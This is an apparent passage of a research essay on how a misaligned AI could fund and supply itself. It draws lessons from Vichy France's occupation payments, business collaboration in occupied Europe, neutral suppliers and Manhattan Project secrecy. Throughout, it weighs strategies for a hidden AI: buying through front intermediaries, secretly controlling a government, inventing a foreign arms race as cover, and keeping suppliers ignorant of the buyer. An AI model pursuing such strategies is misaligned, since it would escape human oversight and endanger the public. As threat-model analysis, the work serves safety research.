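Renting computing clusters spreads their cost over time. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for access to its Colossus and Colossus II clusters, according to InterCapital's *meet the father of claude*. Epoch AI, a research institute, put the power capacity of Colossus II alone at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so an AI running there could lose its machines over an ordinary commercial dispute.

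Investors supply far more than customers do. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), and its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) lists the company's computing commitments as more than $70 billion over twelve months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and a further $450 billion by 2045, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI has committed to spend around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Neither company could meet these commitments at its present revenue, so both depend on growth that investors and lenders expect but have not yet seen.

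Some of those investors are also suppliers. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to buyers including Nvidia, TSMC, Micron, Broadcom and AMD, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. These companies now gain from Anthropic's growth through both their orders and their shares. If evidence appeared that Anthropic's AI was misaligned, they would have more to lose by cutting the company off than a supplier that owned no shares.

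Investors can still lose confidence for reasons unrelated to safety. In October, doubts about whether the borrowing behind the AI boom would pay off contributed to a worldwide fall in technology shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). OpenAI later reduced the size of its latest funding round. A slump could cut off a misaligned AI's chips and power even if no one suspected the AI. The AI could reduce this risk by being useful to customers.

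### Money an AI would have to find for itself

An AI working through intermediaries could sell software, research or financial trading under somebody else's name. Demand for AI services is growing, and Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.58 billion in 2025. But Anthropic sells openly, with 5,300 employees and a well-known product, and it still spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 cents for every dollar of revenue. A hidden AI would have similar computing costs, and its competitors could rent models about as good as it is. It could plausibly earn enough to keep a modest operation running, but to grow to Anthropic's size it would need customers who ask who they are dealing with.

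Borrowing works best for companies that already have assets, such as SpaceX, which reached a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers. A lender on that scale wants to see accounts, contracts and a borrower it can sue, while shareholders want to know who runs the company and how it makes money. An intermediary with real sales and a clean history might satisfy both, so outside finance could expand a business the AI secretly controlled if it was already doing well, but would do little for one that had just started.

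Theft doesn't require anyone's consent, but victims try to recover their money. The FBI blamed North Korea for taking about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Even a theft that large would pay for about five weeks of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX. A thief would also have to convert the proceeds into money that a cloud company or utility accepts while investigators try to trace them. Stolen funds might get a small operation started, but suppliers of expensive equipment want customers who can pay for years.

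Sellers often take money from customers they would have refused if they had known more about them. Anthropic, which has strong reasons to care who uses its models, estimated that 5 to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. That share of nine months' revenue is about $2 billion. A hidden AI with money could probably find sellers for many ordinary things, but what it could raise alone would only be enough to rent equipment rather than own it.

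A government does not have this difficulty, because it can tax every firm in the country, borrow from savers who trust it, and create money with the help of its central bank. An AI that controlled those decisions could place larger orders than any company, as long as officials carried out its decisions and people kept accepting the currency. Occupied France shows in unusual detail how far a controlling power can go in raising money this way.

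### How France paid for the German orders

Germany defeated France in June 1940 but left most economic policy to the French government at Vichy. The armistice required that government to pay Germany an occupation levy, which Germany could spend on French goods. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) traces how the French raised the money.

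Germany initially demanded 20 million marks a day, or 400 million francs, far more than it cost to keep its troops in France. At first the Germans could not spend it all. In May 1941, after France protested and offered shares in Polish and Balkan companies that Germany wanted, they cut the charge to 300 million francs. Then the invasion of the Soviet Union failed to bring a quick victory, Germany mobilised its whole economy, and its purchasing agents spent everything in the account. In December 1942 the charge rose to 500 million francs a day.

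France's total payments to Germany, including trade credit, came to 19.5% of French GDP in 1940, about 37% in both 1941 and 1942, and 55.5% in 1943. The true shares were somewhat lower, because official GDP leaves out a large black market. Even so, very few states have ever transferred so much. The historian Alan Milward, whose figures Occhino and colleagues use, estimated that over the whole war Germany drew revenue from the occupied countries equal to 40% of its own taxes, and that 42% of this revenue came from France.

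The Banque de France, the central bank, credited francs to an account of the Reichskreditkassen, the credit offices that financed the German army. A German buyer ordered goods from a French company and paid from this account. The payment itself was no different from a good customer's, and the company used the francs to pay its workers and suppliers, as it would have after any other sale.

The exchange rate also favored Germany, which fixed the mark at 20 francs. That was about 50% above the mark's value at the dollar exchange rates of June 1940, and even further above its value at the pound rates of 1939. French goods were therefore cheap for anyone paid in marks. The rate also raised the cost of the levy in francs, since 20 million marks a day came to 400 million francs instead of about 267 million. French producers had good reason to sell to Germany, and when Vichy proposed a heavy tax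 on the profits from these exports, Germany insisted on a low one.

Trade between France and Germany went through a clearing account, which set each country's purchases against the other's and left only the balance owing. A French exporter earned marks that could be spent only on German goods. The central bank took these marks and gave the exporter francs. Because Germany bought much more than it sold, the marks piled up, and by the end of 1943 Germany owed France 118.8 billion francs. That December, the finance minister, Pierre Cathala, was still claiming that Germany would one day repay the debt.

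Romania had the same kind of account with Germany, but its central bank refused to buy an exporter's marks until a Romanian importer wanted them. Exporters had to wait for their money, so they could see that Germany was not really paying. In France, exporters got their cash at once and the state kept the bad debt. A firm holding such a debt would soon have stopped selling, but Vichy was under pressure from the German army in the country and Germany's hold on nearly a million French prisoners of war.

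Arnoult, a French inspector-general of finances, wrote that the Germans had always paid properly, but "they paid with the money that they stole from us". Occhino and colleagues point out that he overlooks the looting that followed the defeat. Milward put German booty from France at 154 billion francs in 1938 prices, about a third of it military equipment. The Germans took most of this in 1940, then moved to the levy, which brought in far more and gave French managers a reason to co-operate. Whatever other motives firms had for accepting German orders, Germany could pay them because it forced the French government to supply the money.

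### Taxes, bonds and new money

From 1940 to 1944, Vichy covered 30% of its total spending, including the levy, with taxes, 36% with borrowing and 34% with newly created money. The United States also used all three in the Second World War, but taxes covered 48% of its spending and new money only 21%.

French officials remembered the inflation of the 1920s and tried to bring the newly created francs back before people could spend them. They called this the policy of the circuit. The central bank lent to the government, the government paid the Germans, the Germans paid French suppliers, and the suppliers and their workers put what they could not spend into banks. The banks bought government bonds with the deposits, and the government used the proceeds to repay the central bank. Short-term government bonds rose from a third of bank portfolios in 1938 to 90% by the end of 1943.

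The circuit worked only while people had nowhere better to put their savings. Vichy froze wages, controlled prices, rationed goods and required payment by cheque for anything over 3,000 francs. When investors bought shares to protect themselves against inflation, the authorities capped dividends and limited how far a share price could rise in one day, at one point to 1%. Two former finance ministers said after the war that nobody had felt forced to buy bonds. Occhino and colleagues disagree about the banks, because a German commissioner supervised them and the banks could work out what he expected even without a formal rule.

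An AI in hidden control of a government could use the same arrangement, in which the state raises the money and firms earn it, without threatening any supplier. But the levy was no secret, and the French paid it because they had lost a war. A hidden AI would have to give the public another reason for the spending. A race with a foreign power would be a sufficient reason, since governments have raised huge sums for that before.

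The AI would also need officials who kept the system working. Vichy's ministers could have let inflation reduce the value of the payments, and Occhino and colleagues say the German charges seemed to offer that opportunity. The ministers refused, partly to protect French savers and partly because they expected direct German rule to be worse. Cathala called the defence of the franc a "national duty". Officials who believed they were serving their own elected government would have even less reason to sabotage the system, unless they discovered who was directing it.

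### Money needs goods behind it

Vichy could create francs but not the coal, food and clothing that people wanted to buy with them. By 1944, French wages had risen about 60% and official prices about 150%, so an hour's work bought roughly a third less than before the war, even if everything was available at official prices. The Germans paid their French workers more than the law allowed French companies to pay, which attracted labour to German orders but undermined the wage controls meant to hold inflation down. In the 2006 model of Occhino and colleagues, the occupation payments cost the French the equivalent of 16% of their consumption for twenty years. The published version, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2008), calls the cut "severe" and treats its estimates as a lower bound.

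Higher wages also failed to attract more than a small number of French workers to factories in Germany. In 1942 Vichy offered to exchange workers for prisoners of war, and in February 1943 it introduced compulsory labour service. By that autumn 1.4 million French civilians and prisoners were working in Germany, about 10% of the French labour force. The draft convinced many Frenchmen to join the resistance and took workers from French factories that were filling German orders. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, eventually exempted workers in selected plants.

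A paid worker keeps turning up because the wage buys something. That sets a limit on how much of an economy's output an AI could take for its own use while still relying on pay. Suppose that people at first consume everything the economy produces beyond its normal investment, and that output then grows at a rate g each year. After t years, output is (1 + g)^t times what it was. If total human consumption stays at its old level, everything extra is available for other uses, and as a share of the new total output this is:

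1 − 1/(1 + g)^t

At 3% growth, 14% of output is available after five years. At 10% growth, it is 38%.

| Growth per year | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 14% | 26% |
| 10% | 9% | 38% | 61% |
| 30% | 23% | 73% | 93% |

The French economy was shrinking, so by this measure Germany could have taken nothing without making the French poorer. Germany took about 37% of French GDP in 1941. An economy growing at 3% a year would need almost sixteen years before it could give up that share without leaving people poorer than when it started, and one growing at 10% would need about five. The United States spent 188% of a year's pre-war GDP on the Second World War, while Vichy's payments over four years came to 111% of France's. Both countries used price controls, rationing and pressure on savers, but American output rose strongly.

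The formula favors the AI by assuming that nobody was diverting anything at the start, that the population stays constant and that faster growth needs no extra investment. If the population grows by 1% a year and each person's consumption stays level, the 14% falls to about 9%. If a quarter of output must go to investment throughout, the 38% falls to about 28%. A chip factory also needs specific inputs, and electricity, copper or skilled technicians could run short while the economy as a whole still had plenty to spare.

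Savings can fund payments beyond that limit for a while. In occupied France, households put money into banks partly because rationing left them little to buy, and they expected to spend it after the war. Their labour had already gone into German orders. After the liberation, rapid inflation wiped out much of the government's debt, so many savers never got back what they had put in. An AI that expected to be self-sufficient before its debts fell due would have no reason to worry about repaying them. If it were operating inside its developer, it would also have no reason to worry about returns to the developer's investors, who are paying now for profits they hope to see in the 2030s.

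The limit is currently far off. The big technology companies plan $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, which is less than 1% of world output, and ordinary growth adds several times that much in a year. An AI inside its developer could therefore receive far more chips and power than it does today without leaving workers worse off overall. The limit would matter if an AI were trying to become self-sufficient, especially if it had to do so quickly in a slow-growing economy. Past the limit, extra money would mostly raise prices, as it did in France, and people would start to ask where the goods were going.

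## Why companies in occupied Europe worked for the occupier

Most companies in occupied Europe kept producing even though they knew where their goods were going. The occupation levy explains how Germany could pay them, but not why they accepted orders from a country that had just invaded theirs. A misaligned AI that needed willing collaborators would be asking people for something similar, so it helps to know what persuaded the French, the Belgians, the Dutch and the Danes.

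*Collaboration in wartime France, 1940–1944* (Fabian Lemmes, 2008) uses "collaboration" only for cooperation that was to some extent a choice. Every occupation involves some cooperation, because bakers have to bake and trains have to run. Lemmes starts from three types of collaboration that French historians often use. Some firms worked for the Germans out of political conviction, some for profit, and some because they expected to go under otherwise.

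### Conviction, profit and survival

Few companies worked for the occupier out of conviction. The usual example is Sainrapt et Brice, a construction company whose head, Louis-Pierre Brice, had always admired Germany and its technology. The company worked on sites inside Germany, partnered there with the large German builder Hochtief, and tested one of Brice's inventions with the German navy and Siemens. Yet German work made up only 40% of its turnover from 1940 to 1944, a smaller share than at many builders not known for pro-German views. The company also seems to have started this work in 1941 at least partly because it risked losing its equipment. A German official who cared only about construction output would have had little reason to prefer Brice to a competitor who disliked Germans.

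Even among Frenchmen who volunteered to fight for Germany, only a minority believed in the cause. About 13,400 men volunteered for a legion that fought the Soviet Union. In autumn 1941, the German military administration estimated that 30 to 40% of the volunteers were idealists and described the rest as unemployed men and adventurers.

Profit and survival are harder to separate, since a firm that never makes a profit will not survive. The clearest cases of firms working only for profit are those that had no earlier business to save. France had almost 20% more public-works companies in March 1945 than in 1939, and many founders had started theirs only to profit from German building projects. Some of these companies had no machines or know-how, and recruited workers to rent out to the Organisation Todt, the German state construction body that built fortifications, submarine bases and airfields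 across occupied Europe.

Over four years, French industry received German orders worth about 10 billion Reichsmark, or 200 billion francs at the rate Germany had fixed, and completed more than 60% of them. Just before the Allied landings in June 1944, a third of French industrial output was for German purposes. In the northern zone, which Germany had occupied from the start, the share was half. One defence of French industry is that firms accepted German orders and then failed to carry them out. Lemmes thinks the completion rate at least partly refutes this, because many of the orders came late in the war, when Allied bombing and shortages of energy and transport also hindered production.

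Construction accounted for as much as half of this work. At least 1,000 to 1,500 French companies built for the Germans, and Lemmes suspects the true number was higher. France had about 3,000 public-works firms, so probably a third or more of them took part. German projects made up about 50% of the construction industry's turnover in 1942 and 80% in the first half of 1944.

### How the work began, and why firms kept at it

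Many of the large French and German companies had worked together before. Under the Dawes Plan of 1924, Germany paid part of its First World War reparations by building things in France and the French colonies, and French and German firms did the work together. In 1940 the German companies contacted their old partners. Lemmes thinks this history made it easier for French managers to agree to work with them, because they could tell themselves that they were resuming a business relationship.

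Sometimes French companies approached German ones. In spring 1941 the construction company Batignolles asked its former partner Dyckerhoff & Widmann to help it wind up a business in Yugoslavia, which Germany had just invaded. The German firm saw a chance to buy 30% of Batignolles and to reduce competition after the war. Batignolles lost interest once the new Croatian state began the liquidation itself, and it was able to let the deal lapse despite the occupation.

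Elsewhere, the Germans took over French building sites while the builders were still working there. Two subsidiaries of the company Campenon Bernard had been working in the harbour at Brest since 1935 when the German navy arrived. Officials in the French navy ministry wanted the subsidiaries to stay, because otherwise German firms would do the work and might take the French companies' machines. The people on the site went on doing much the same work for a different customer.

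From August 1942 the occupation authorities also recruited firms systematically. The French construction industry's committee, which every company had to join, listed suitable firms and what they could do. It agreed to this after a German official guaranteed that the firms and their staff would not have to work in Germany. Small firms more often dealt with a local army office or a nearby German builder. In a few cases, somebody with a good contact at the Organisation Todt founded a company to make use of that contact.

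Lemmes argues that these beginnings mattered because firms found it increasingly hard to stop once they had started. German pressure closed most French building sites, so firms had less and less other work to go back to. The Germans controlled materials and labour more tightly, and permanent liaison offices linked the firms to their customer. Some companies did stop, though. The accounts that firms had to submit to a French commission after the war show that several did a lot of work for the Germans in 1940 and 1941 but none on the Atlantic Wall, the chain of coastal defences that became the largest project from 1942.

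As the Germans ran short of builders, they had to offer better terms to the firms they needed. Campenon Bernard, for example, began as a subcontractor to the German company Julius Berger and later became its partner, with a share in building the submarine base at Bordeaux.

### What a refusal cost

German customers paid well and were the only buyers for many products. Their orders also came with coal, steel or cement that firms could not otherwise get. Subcontractors, however, complained to the Organisation Todt that the German main contractors kept most of the profit and paid late, and the organisation's French headquarters took the problem seriously.

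The threats were real too. The Germans could seize machines, withhold raw materials, deport workers, and fine or close a firm. They could also arrest managers, though they very rarely sent one to a camp. After the first weeks of the occupation they looted much less, but occasional seizures reminded other firms what could happen to them.

French companies were not punished for turning down offers from German firms, and nobody forced them to work inside Germany. Companies with scarce skills could choose among offers. Two well-known public-works companies, Fougerolle and Hersent, took little or no German work and survived, though they had much less to do. Some firms refused all dealings with the Germans, and a few of these closed down.

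These facts fit together if the danger lay in refusing all German work. A manager could decline one contract as an ordinary business decision, but if he kept valuable machines idle while the Germans needed them, he might lose them, and with them any hope of rebuilding the firm after the war. So it made sense to take some German work, and the more a firm took, the safer its staff were from deportation. Many young Frenchmen looked for jobs on Organisation Todt sites to avoid deportation, because they objected more to working in Germany than to working for the Germans.

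In effect, Germany compensated companies partly by exempting them from its own measures. An ordinary customer, such as a company that buys valves, can offer more money, but it can't offer to exempt the valve maker's employees from such measures.

The Vichy government also encouraged French firms to accept German orders because it hoped to trade industrial production for political favours. This gave managers a legal framework and a patriotic reason for doing so. Many large companies were talking to German buyers by the summer of 1940 without waiting for this encouragement, and Vichy often had to approve contracts that the two sides had already agreed.

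Lemmes concludes that firms collaborated mainly because the occupier created conditions in which cooperation looked like their own best interest, rather than because of direct force or political commitment. Many building firms had to do some work for the Germans to survive, but they could often decide how much, and nearly always how they did it.

His conclusion is convincing, but it only partly supports the idea that payment can replace force. The Germans did not need to threaten each firm because they had already used force on the whole country. They had cut off its foreign markets, taken control of its raw materials and closed its building sites. A misaligned AI could set similar conditions if it ran a government, but if it bought through intermediaries, it would be only one of its suppliers' many customers.

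### Belgium's bankers

In Belgium a handful of financiers made the decision for much of the country's industry. The historian John Gillingham, in *The Politics of Business in the Economic Grossraum*, places the main responsibility for Belgium's part in the German war effort on Belgian and German business. ("Grossraum" was Germany's name for the large economic area it controlled.) The holding company Société Générale controlled nearly half of Belgian iron and steel production, more than a quarter of the coal mines and most of the banking business. Its head, Alexandre Galopin, whom German officials called the uncrowned king of Belgium, led a committee of business leaders that in practice set economic policy once the government went into exile.

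The committee wanted Belgian industry to go back to work, a policy historians call the Galopin doctrine. In principle, firms were not to make weapons. Belgium had to import much of its food, and people remembered that Germany had deported unemployed Belgians for forced labour in the First World War. The committee also hoped that if Belgium produced what Germany needed, Hitler would let Belgians run their own affairs.

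The German administration in Brussels had no more than about 1,000 staff and could not have managed Belgian industry itself. Business leaders managed it instead, setting up cartels and supply offices on the German model to distribute orders and raw materials. In August 1940 Belgium advanced the military government 3 billion francs, officially for occupation costs but really to encourage German purchases. The decision was made at Société Générale's headquarters, and the senior official in the finance ministry heard about it a week later. According to German reports, Belgian employers cut wages so sharply in June 1940 that the occupiers, worried about public order, told them to reverse the cuts.

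Two German banks tried different ways of getting into Belgian finance. In August 1940 Karl Goetz of the Dresdner Bank came to Brussels to negotiate for large shareholdings. When the Belgians refused, he warned them of dire consequences, but he left without any shares. The Deutsche Bank, which had worked with Société Générale before the war, paid generously. It bought the Belgians' shares in a Romanian bank at an exchange rate that raised the price by about 40%, and took over half of their stake in a Luxembourg bank at twice the shares' face value.

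An unusual clause in the Luxembourg contract required the Deutsche Bank to return the shares on the same terms if the war had an "unfavorable outcome". In 1940, with Germany at its strongest, both banks were already planning for a possible German defeat, and they expected to be in business together whether Germany won or lost.

By 1941, 72% of Belgian exports went to Germany, compared with 12% before the war. Only about a quarter of the steel Belgium made during the occupation went into goods for its own civilian market. Official Belgian estimates for 1942 and 1943 put the German share of vehicle production at 71 and 78%, of shipbuilding at about 84%, and of aircraft work at nearly all of it. Companies can't have followed the rule against making weapons very closely. Small producers also took part. Basket weavers in Limburg made baskets for shell casings, and woodworkers in the Ardennes contracted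 to supply shoes for Auschwitz, perhaps without knowing what sort of camp it was.

For a while Belgian firms could have done more than the Germans asked. In spring 1941 German planners set a target of 100 million Reichsmark of Belgian deliveries a month, but Belgium did not reach it until September because German industry was not placing enough orders. Gillingham suggests several reasons for the lack of orders, including paperwork, a shortage of labour and a fear of building up future competitors. He thinks that, apart from raw materials, the only obstacle to getting more out of Belgium was German greed and incompetence.

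He considers opportunism among businessmen the best one-word explanation for Germany's success in occupied Europe. Hein Klemann, an economic historian in Rotterdam, calls economic collaboration a "meaningless concept" in the ERIM interview *Business History meets... Hein Klemann*, because almost anything a firm makes in an occupied country helps the occupier. If a Dutch factory makes toys for German children, a German toy factory can make something for the army. He also points out that in 1940 nobody had any sign that the Allies would win. Companies saw a lost war, an economy at a standstill and a government that had stopped placing orders.

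Orders for harmless goods, such as Klemann's toys, make it harder to blame a particular firm, and they would also make it harder to cut off a hostile AI's supplies. An AI with access to a large economy could use the capacity that these orders freed elsewhere, so a boycott of obviously dangerous orders would miss much of what sustained it. But parts of the Belgian record don't fit Klemann's account, because a firm that only wanted to keep its staff employed didn't need to cut their wages or advance the occupier 3 billion francs.

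### The Netherlands, Denmark and Ford's French factory

*Paying for Hitler's War*, by Scherner and White, draws comparable figures from a survey of the occupied economies by Klemann and Sergei Kudryashov and from other work. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, and Denmark about a tenth. Money from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs. In Western Europe, Germany came to rely more on production than on plunder. This kept the economies there functioning, according to a summary of Klemann and Kudryashov's argument in the Wilson Center's *Occupied Economies*.

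Dutch industry had been in a slump for years, and German demand brought it a boom in the first part of the occupation. At the same time, Klemann and Kudryashov estimate, Dutch farmers hid about 20 to 25% of their output from the authorities. Profit motivated both the factories that filled German orders and the farmers who cheated the Germans.

Denmark's low figure does not show that Danish firms were more reluctant, because the country had less heavy industry and Germany mainly wanted food from it. Denmark also kept its own government until August 1943, which gave it more room to bargain. Danish companies made good profits during the occupation, and after the war people hushed this up because it did not fit the accepted story of shared suffering. That silence is a reason for caution with all of this evidence, as is the fact that much of what firms later said about their motives comes from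 people who faced trial, a purge commission or their neighbours' disapproval.

*The Politics of Industrial Collaboration during World War II* (Horn and Imlay, 2014) traces how the Ford Motor Company's French subsidiary supplied the German army from 1940 until the liberation, while dealing with the demands of French, German and American authorities. The subsidiary later claimed that it had deliberately built fewer vehicles than it could have. That claim is hard to test from output alone, because British bombers had hit its factory at Poissy in 1942 and every vehicle maker in France was short of steel and electricity. Production would have been low even if everyone there had been trying hard. A firm that did hold back would also have avoided putting the order in writing.

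The broadest comparison is *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), in which the political scientist Peter Liberman studies occupations from Belgium in the First World War to Eastern Europe in the Cold War. He concludes that a ruthless invader can profit from a modern industrial society, and estimates that a conquered country is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally. Western Europeans contributed far more per person to the German war economy than Poles, Ukrainians or Greeks did, partly because they were more productive. With a few heroic exceptions, he writes, Western Europeans "appeared willing to collaborate indefinitely".

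In Liberman's account, coercion lay behind the collaboration, and invaders who were unwilling to use it met massive popular opposition. He and Lemmes disagree less than they seem to, because Lemmes explains why a particular builder signed a particular contract, while Liberman explains why the builder thought the Germans were there to stay. On both accounts, occupied Europe is a poor example of payment working on its own.

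Alex Danchev, reviewing Liberman's book in Times Higher Education (*Vassals can be good for you*, 1996), found it clever but unconvincing. He objected that Liberman counts only what the conqueror takes from the conquered. The invasion of Belgium in 1914 brought Britain into the First World War, and Hitler's conquests united a stronger coalition against him. This seems right as history. It also points to an advantage for a misaligned AI that stayed hidden, since people would not form a coalition against a conquest they hadn't noticed.

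### Neutral suppliers

Sweden, Switzerland and Portugal are a better test, because Germany never occupied them and their companies still sold it important war materials. Swedish mines supplied high-grade iron ore, and the Swedish company SKF supplied ball bearings, which tanks and aircraft need in large numbers. Swiss firms sold anti-aircraft guns, ammunition and fuses. Portugal sold tungsten, which hardens steel and cutting tools.

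These countries were under pressure. Germany and its allies surrounded Switzerland after June 1940, and both Switzerland and Sweden depended on German coal. But Germany still had to negotiate, and the sellers could hold out for something they wanted. Portugal accepted gold, much of which Germany had looted. It sold tungsten to both Germany and Britain, and their bidding raised the price so high that farmers left their fields to dig for it.

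The most telling case is SKF, which, according to Gillingham, greatly increased its exports to Germany during the war, including the most critical components and machinery, and often shipped more than its own government had authorised. If SKF had been selling only because Sweden was afraid of Germany, it would have had no reason to exceed the limit. It evidently wanted the business, even though it knew what Germany was doing to the rest of Europe.

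Companies in neutral countries stopped selling to Germany when their governments told them to, and those governments acted when the Allies looked likely to win and pressed them hard. Portugal banned tungsten exports in June 1944. Switzerland banned arms exports that October, and Swedish bearing sales to Germany stopped at about the same time. By then the Allies had also spent years buying up supplies to keep them from Germany. These cases suggest that export bans work when a government is willing to impose them and has a stronger power to rely on, but not that many of the companies would have stopped out of conscience.

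### When Germany began to lose

In 1941, a French company that signed a long contract with a German partner might have thought it was preparing for a German-dominated Europe. By 1943, the same contract could ruin the company's owner after the war. Lemmes finds that firms still often distanced themselves from the Germans very late or not at all. Germany's share of construction turnover was highest in 1944, when its prospects in the war were worst.

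Firms kept working for the Germans partly because they were used to the arrangement and had little other work. They also wanted to keep their machines, which the Germans could confiscate until the day they left, because a construction firm with machines would do well when France had to be rebuilt. So although the expectation of an Allied victory gave companies a reason to quit, it also gave them a reason to stay on good terms with the Germans for a few more months.

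Many managers hedged as individuals instead. Jacques Foccart, later a close adviser to Charles de Gaulle, was still doing business with the Organisation Todt when he began to organise a resistance network in autumn 1943. Other businessmen hid weapons, sheltered men avoiding labour service or passed on information. They would have had less information to pass on if their companies had stopped working for the Germans.

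The Germans had too few supervisors to watch the building sites closely, so French firms could work slowly, do poor work, falsify their accounts, or send materials and men to French sites. Lemmes writes that firms gladly took most of these opportunities, but not always to work against the Germans. A firm that falsified its accounts might have done so just to make more money.

Companies could also have business reasons to allow open sabotage. After a British air raid on Peugeot's factory at Sochaux in July 1943 killed many people in the town, the British agent Harry Rée told the company it might avoid another raid if it let saboteurs damage selected machines. Peugeot agreed, and in November explosions inside the plant put important equipment out of action. The owners had patriotic motives too, but sabotage would also cost them less than another raid.

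All this slowed the work without stopping it. French firms left less than 40% of German orders unfinished, partly because of sabotage but also because of bombing, power cuts and orders that came too late to complete. In Belgium, output per shift in the coal mines fell steadily in 1942 and 1943. Gillingham partly blames the Germans, because Göring's agents were buying on the black market at up to thirteen times the official price and the resulting inflation disrupted production.

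### Would companies knowingly supply a hostile AI?

Nearly everyone in these cases knew who the customer was. A builder who poured concrete for gun positions on the Channel coast could see what they were for. The closest thing to a disguise was Rittmann, a firm set up in France by a German, which presented itself as German or French, whichever suited it better. Even then, it worked mostly for the Organisation Todt. So we can learn from these companies about willing collaborators, but not about how many suppliers a front company could fool or for how long.

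Vichy's leaders, by contrast, knew that the buyer was Germany but misjudged Hitler's intentions. They hoped to earn France a place as junior partner in a German Europe. Hitler never meant to give them one but let them go on hoping, and they kept cooperating after they had little left to bargain with. A developer that had misread its own AI's aims would be in a similar position.

The companies also expected to outlive the occupation. They saved their machines for the rebuilding, kept skilled workers out of Germany and, in the Deutsche Bank's case, included terms for a possible defeat in the contract. Germany was murdering millions of people at the time, but most of these managers did not belong to the groups being murdered. Working for the occupier made sense because they thought that France or Belgium, and their company, would survive. An AI that people believed would eventually kill or displace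 everyone could not offer that, and profits would be worth little to people who didn't expect to live to spend them.

But a supplier can believe in such a danger and still sell. Suppose that filling an order would bring it a profit G, that it puts the chance of disaster at p, and that the disaster would cost it L. Suppose also that its refusal would lower the chance of disaster by d. If it thinks only of its own interests, it refuses when

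d × L > (1 − p) × G

The right-hand side is smaller than G because the profit is worth nothing if the disaster happens. A manager who puts the chance of disaster at 10% still counts on 90% of the profit. On the left-hand side, L may be enormous, but d is close to zero for a maker of solvents with a dozen competitors, though it could be large for ASML. So the firms most likely to refuse out of self-interest are the few that nobody can replace. The others would need a legal or moral reason to refuse.

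The comparison with occupied Europe is weakest on law. Vichy and the Belgian business leaders told firms that working for Germany was legal and even patriotic. A government that knew an AI was hostile would presumably say the opposite, and might prosecute anyone who supplied it. When French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923 to collect coal as reparations, the German government told workers and officials not to cooperate and paid many of them to stay at home. They held out from January to September, at a cost that helped destroy the German currency, and the industrialists then agreed to deliver coal. State support could therefore sustain refusal for months even under military occupation, and an AI without an army would have fewer means of overcoming it.

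So whole industries would probably not go on knowingly supplying an AI that most people saw as a threat to everyone, unless the AI already controlled the state. But some people would take its money, either because they doubted the warnings or because they expected to be among those it rewarded. Several hundred French founders started companies to rent labour and sell services to an enemy army, and SKF exceeded its export limits even though Sweden was not occupied. An AI that bought through intermediaries might need only a few dozen such people.

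Those few would be dangerous allies, though, because like Foccart they could take the AI's money while working for the other side. They would have more reason to do so if the AI seemed to be losing. The AI would also have trouble convincing people who knew what it was to trust its promises, since they would wonder what would happen to them once they were no longer useful. It would be safer for the AI if most of the people it paid, including those who signed its contracts, never learned who their customer was.

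## Documented cases of hidden buyers, hidden owners and hidden purposes

Governments, arms dealers and smugglers have often hired workers or bought from suppliers without telling them who they were serving or why. Courts, official historians and reporters have since worked out, for some of these operations, how many people knew the truth, how long it stayed secret and what exposed it.

### The Manhattan Project's workers and suppliers

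The largest of these operations was the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares its plant, payroll and labour force to those of the American car industry. Many more people passed through it. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who charted its hiring from a once-secret report on his blog, Restricted Data (2013), puts the total at over 500,000 in Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*

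Only project officials and top scientists knew what all this work was for, according to Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*. Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, asked at his job interview what he would be doing. The interviewer said only that it was secret. According to Atomic Archive, many workers learned the purpose of their work from radio reports of the bombing of Hiroshima. Charts in Restricted Data show that Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand staff at most, around 2% of the peak workforce.

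Suppliers learned as much as their part of the job required. DuPont had to design and build the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, so its senior managers knew its purpose. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later recalled that DuPont's directors voted to accept the job without turning over the papers describing it, which lay face down in front of them. Because copper was scarce, the US Treasury lent the project more than 13,000 tonnes of silver for its electromagnets, without learning what the magnets were for.

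The directors and the Treasury could see that the customer was their own wartime government, which also had powers no private buyer has. The Espionage Act made it a crime to pass on defence secrets, a censorship office asked newspapers not to mention atomic research, and a high priority rating let the project claim scarce materials ahead of other customers. Many workers lived in new towns that did not appear on maps. Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* describes billboards with instructions to leave behind whatever they saw and heard there.

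Soviet intelligence still penetrated the project. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both physicists at Los Alamos, separately gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, mainly out of conviction. David Greenglass, a machinist there, learned from his wife what he was helping to build. She had heard it from his brother-in-law, a Soviet spy. The American public heard nothing for about three years, until President Truman announced the Hiroshima raid on 6 August 1945. By then the Soviet government, from which it mattered most to keep the secret, already had details of the bomb. Fuchs did not confess until 1950.

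Keeping 130,000 people ignorant was evidently easier than keeping a few thousand informed people loyal. This somewhat favors a misaligned AI, which could do the physicists' part of the work itself and so would need fewer people who understood the whole. But it would also need something like the trust that led DuPont's directors not to look at their papers. An AI inside a respected developer or in hidden control of a government might be able to count on such trust, but a front company could not.

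### A mining ship that never mined

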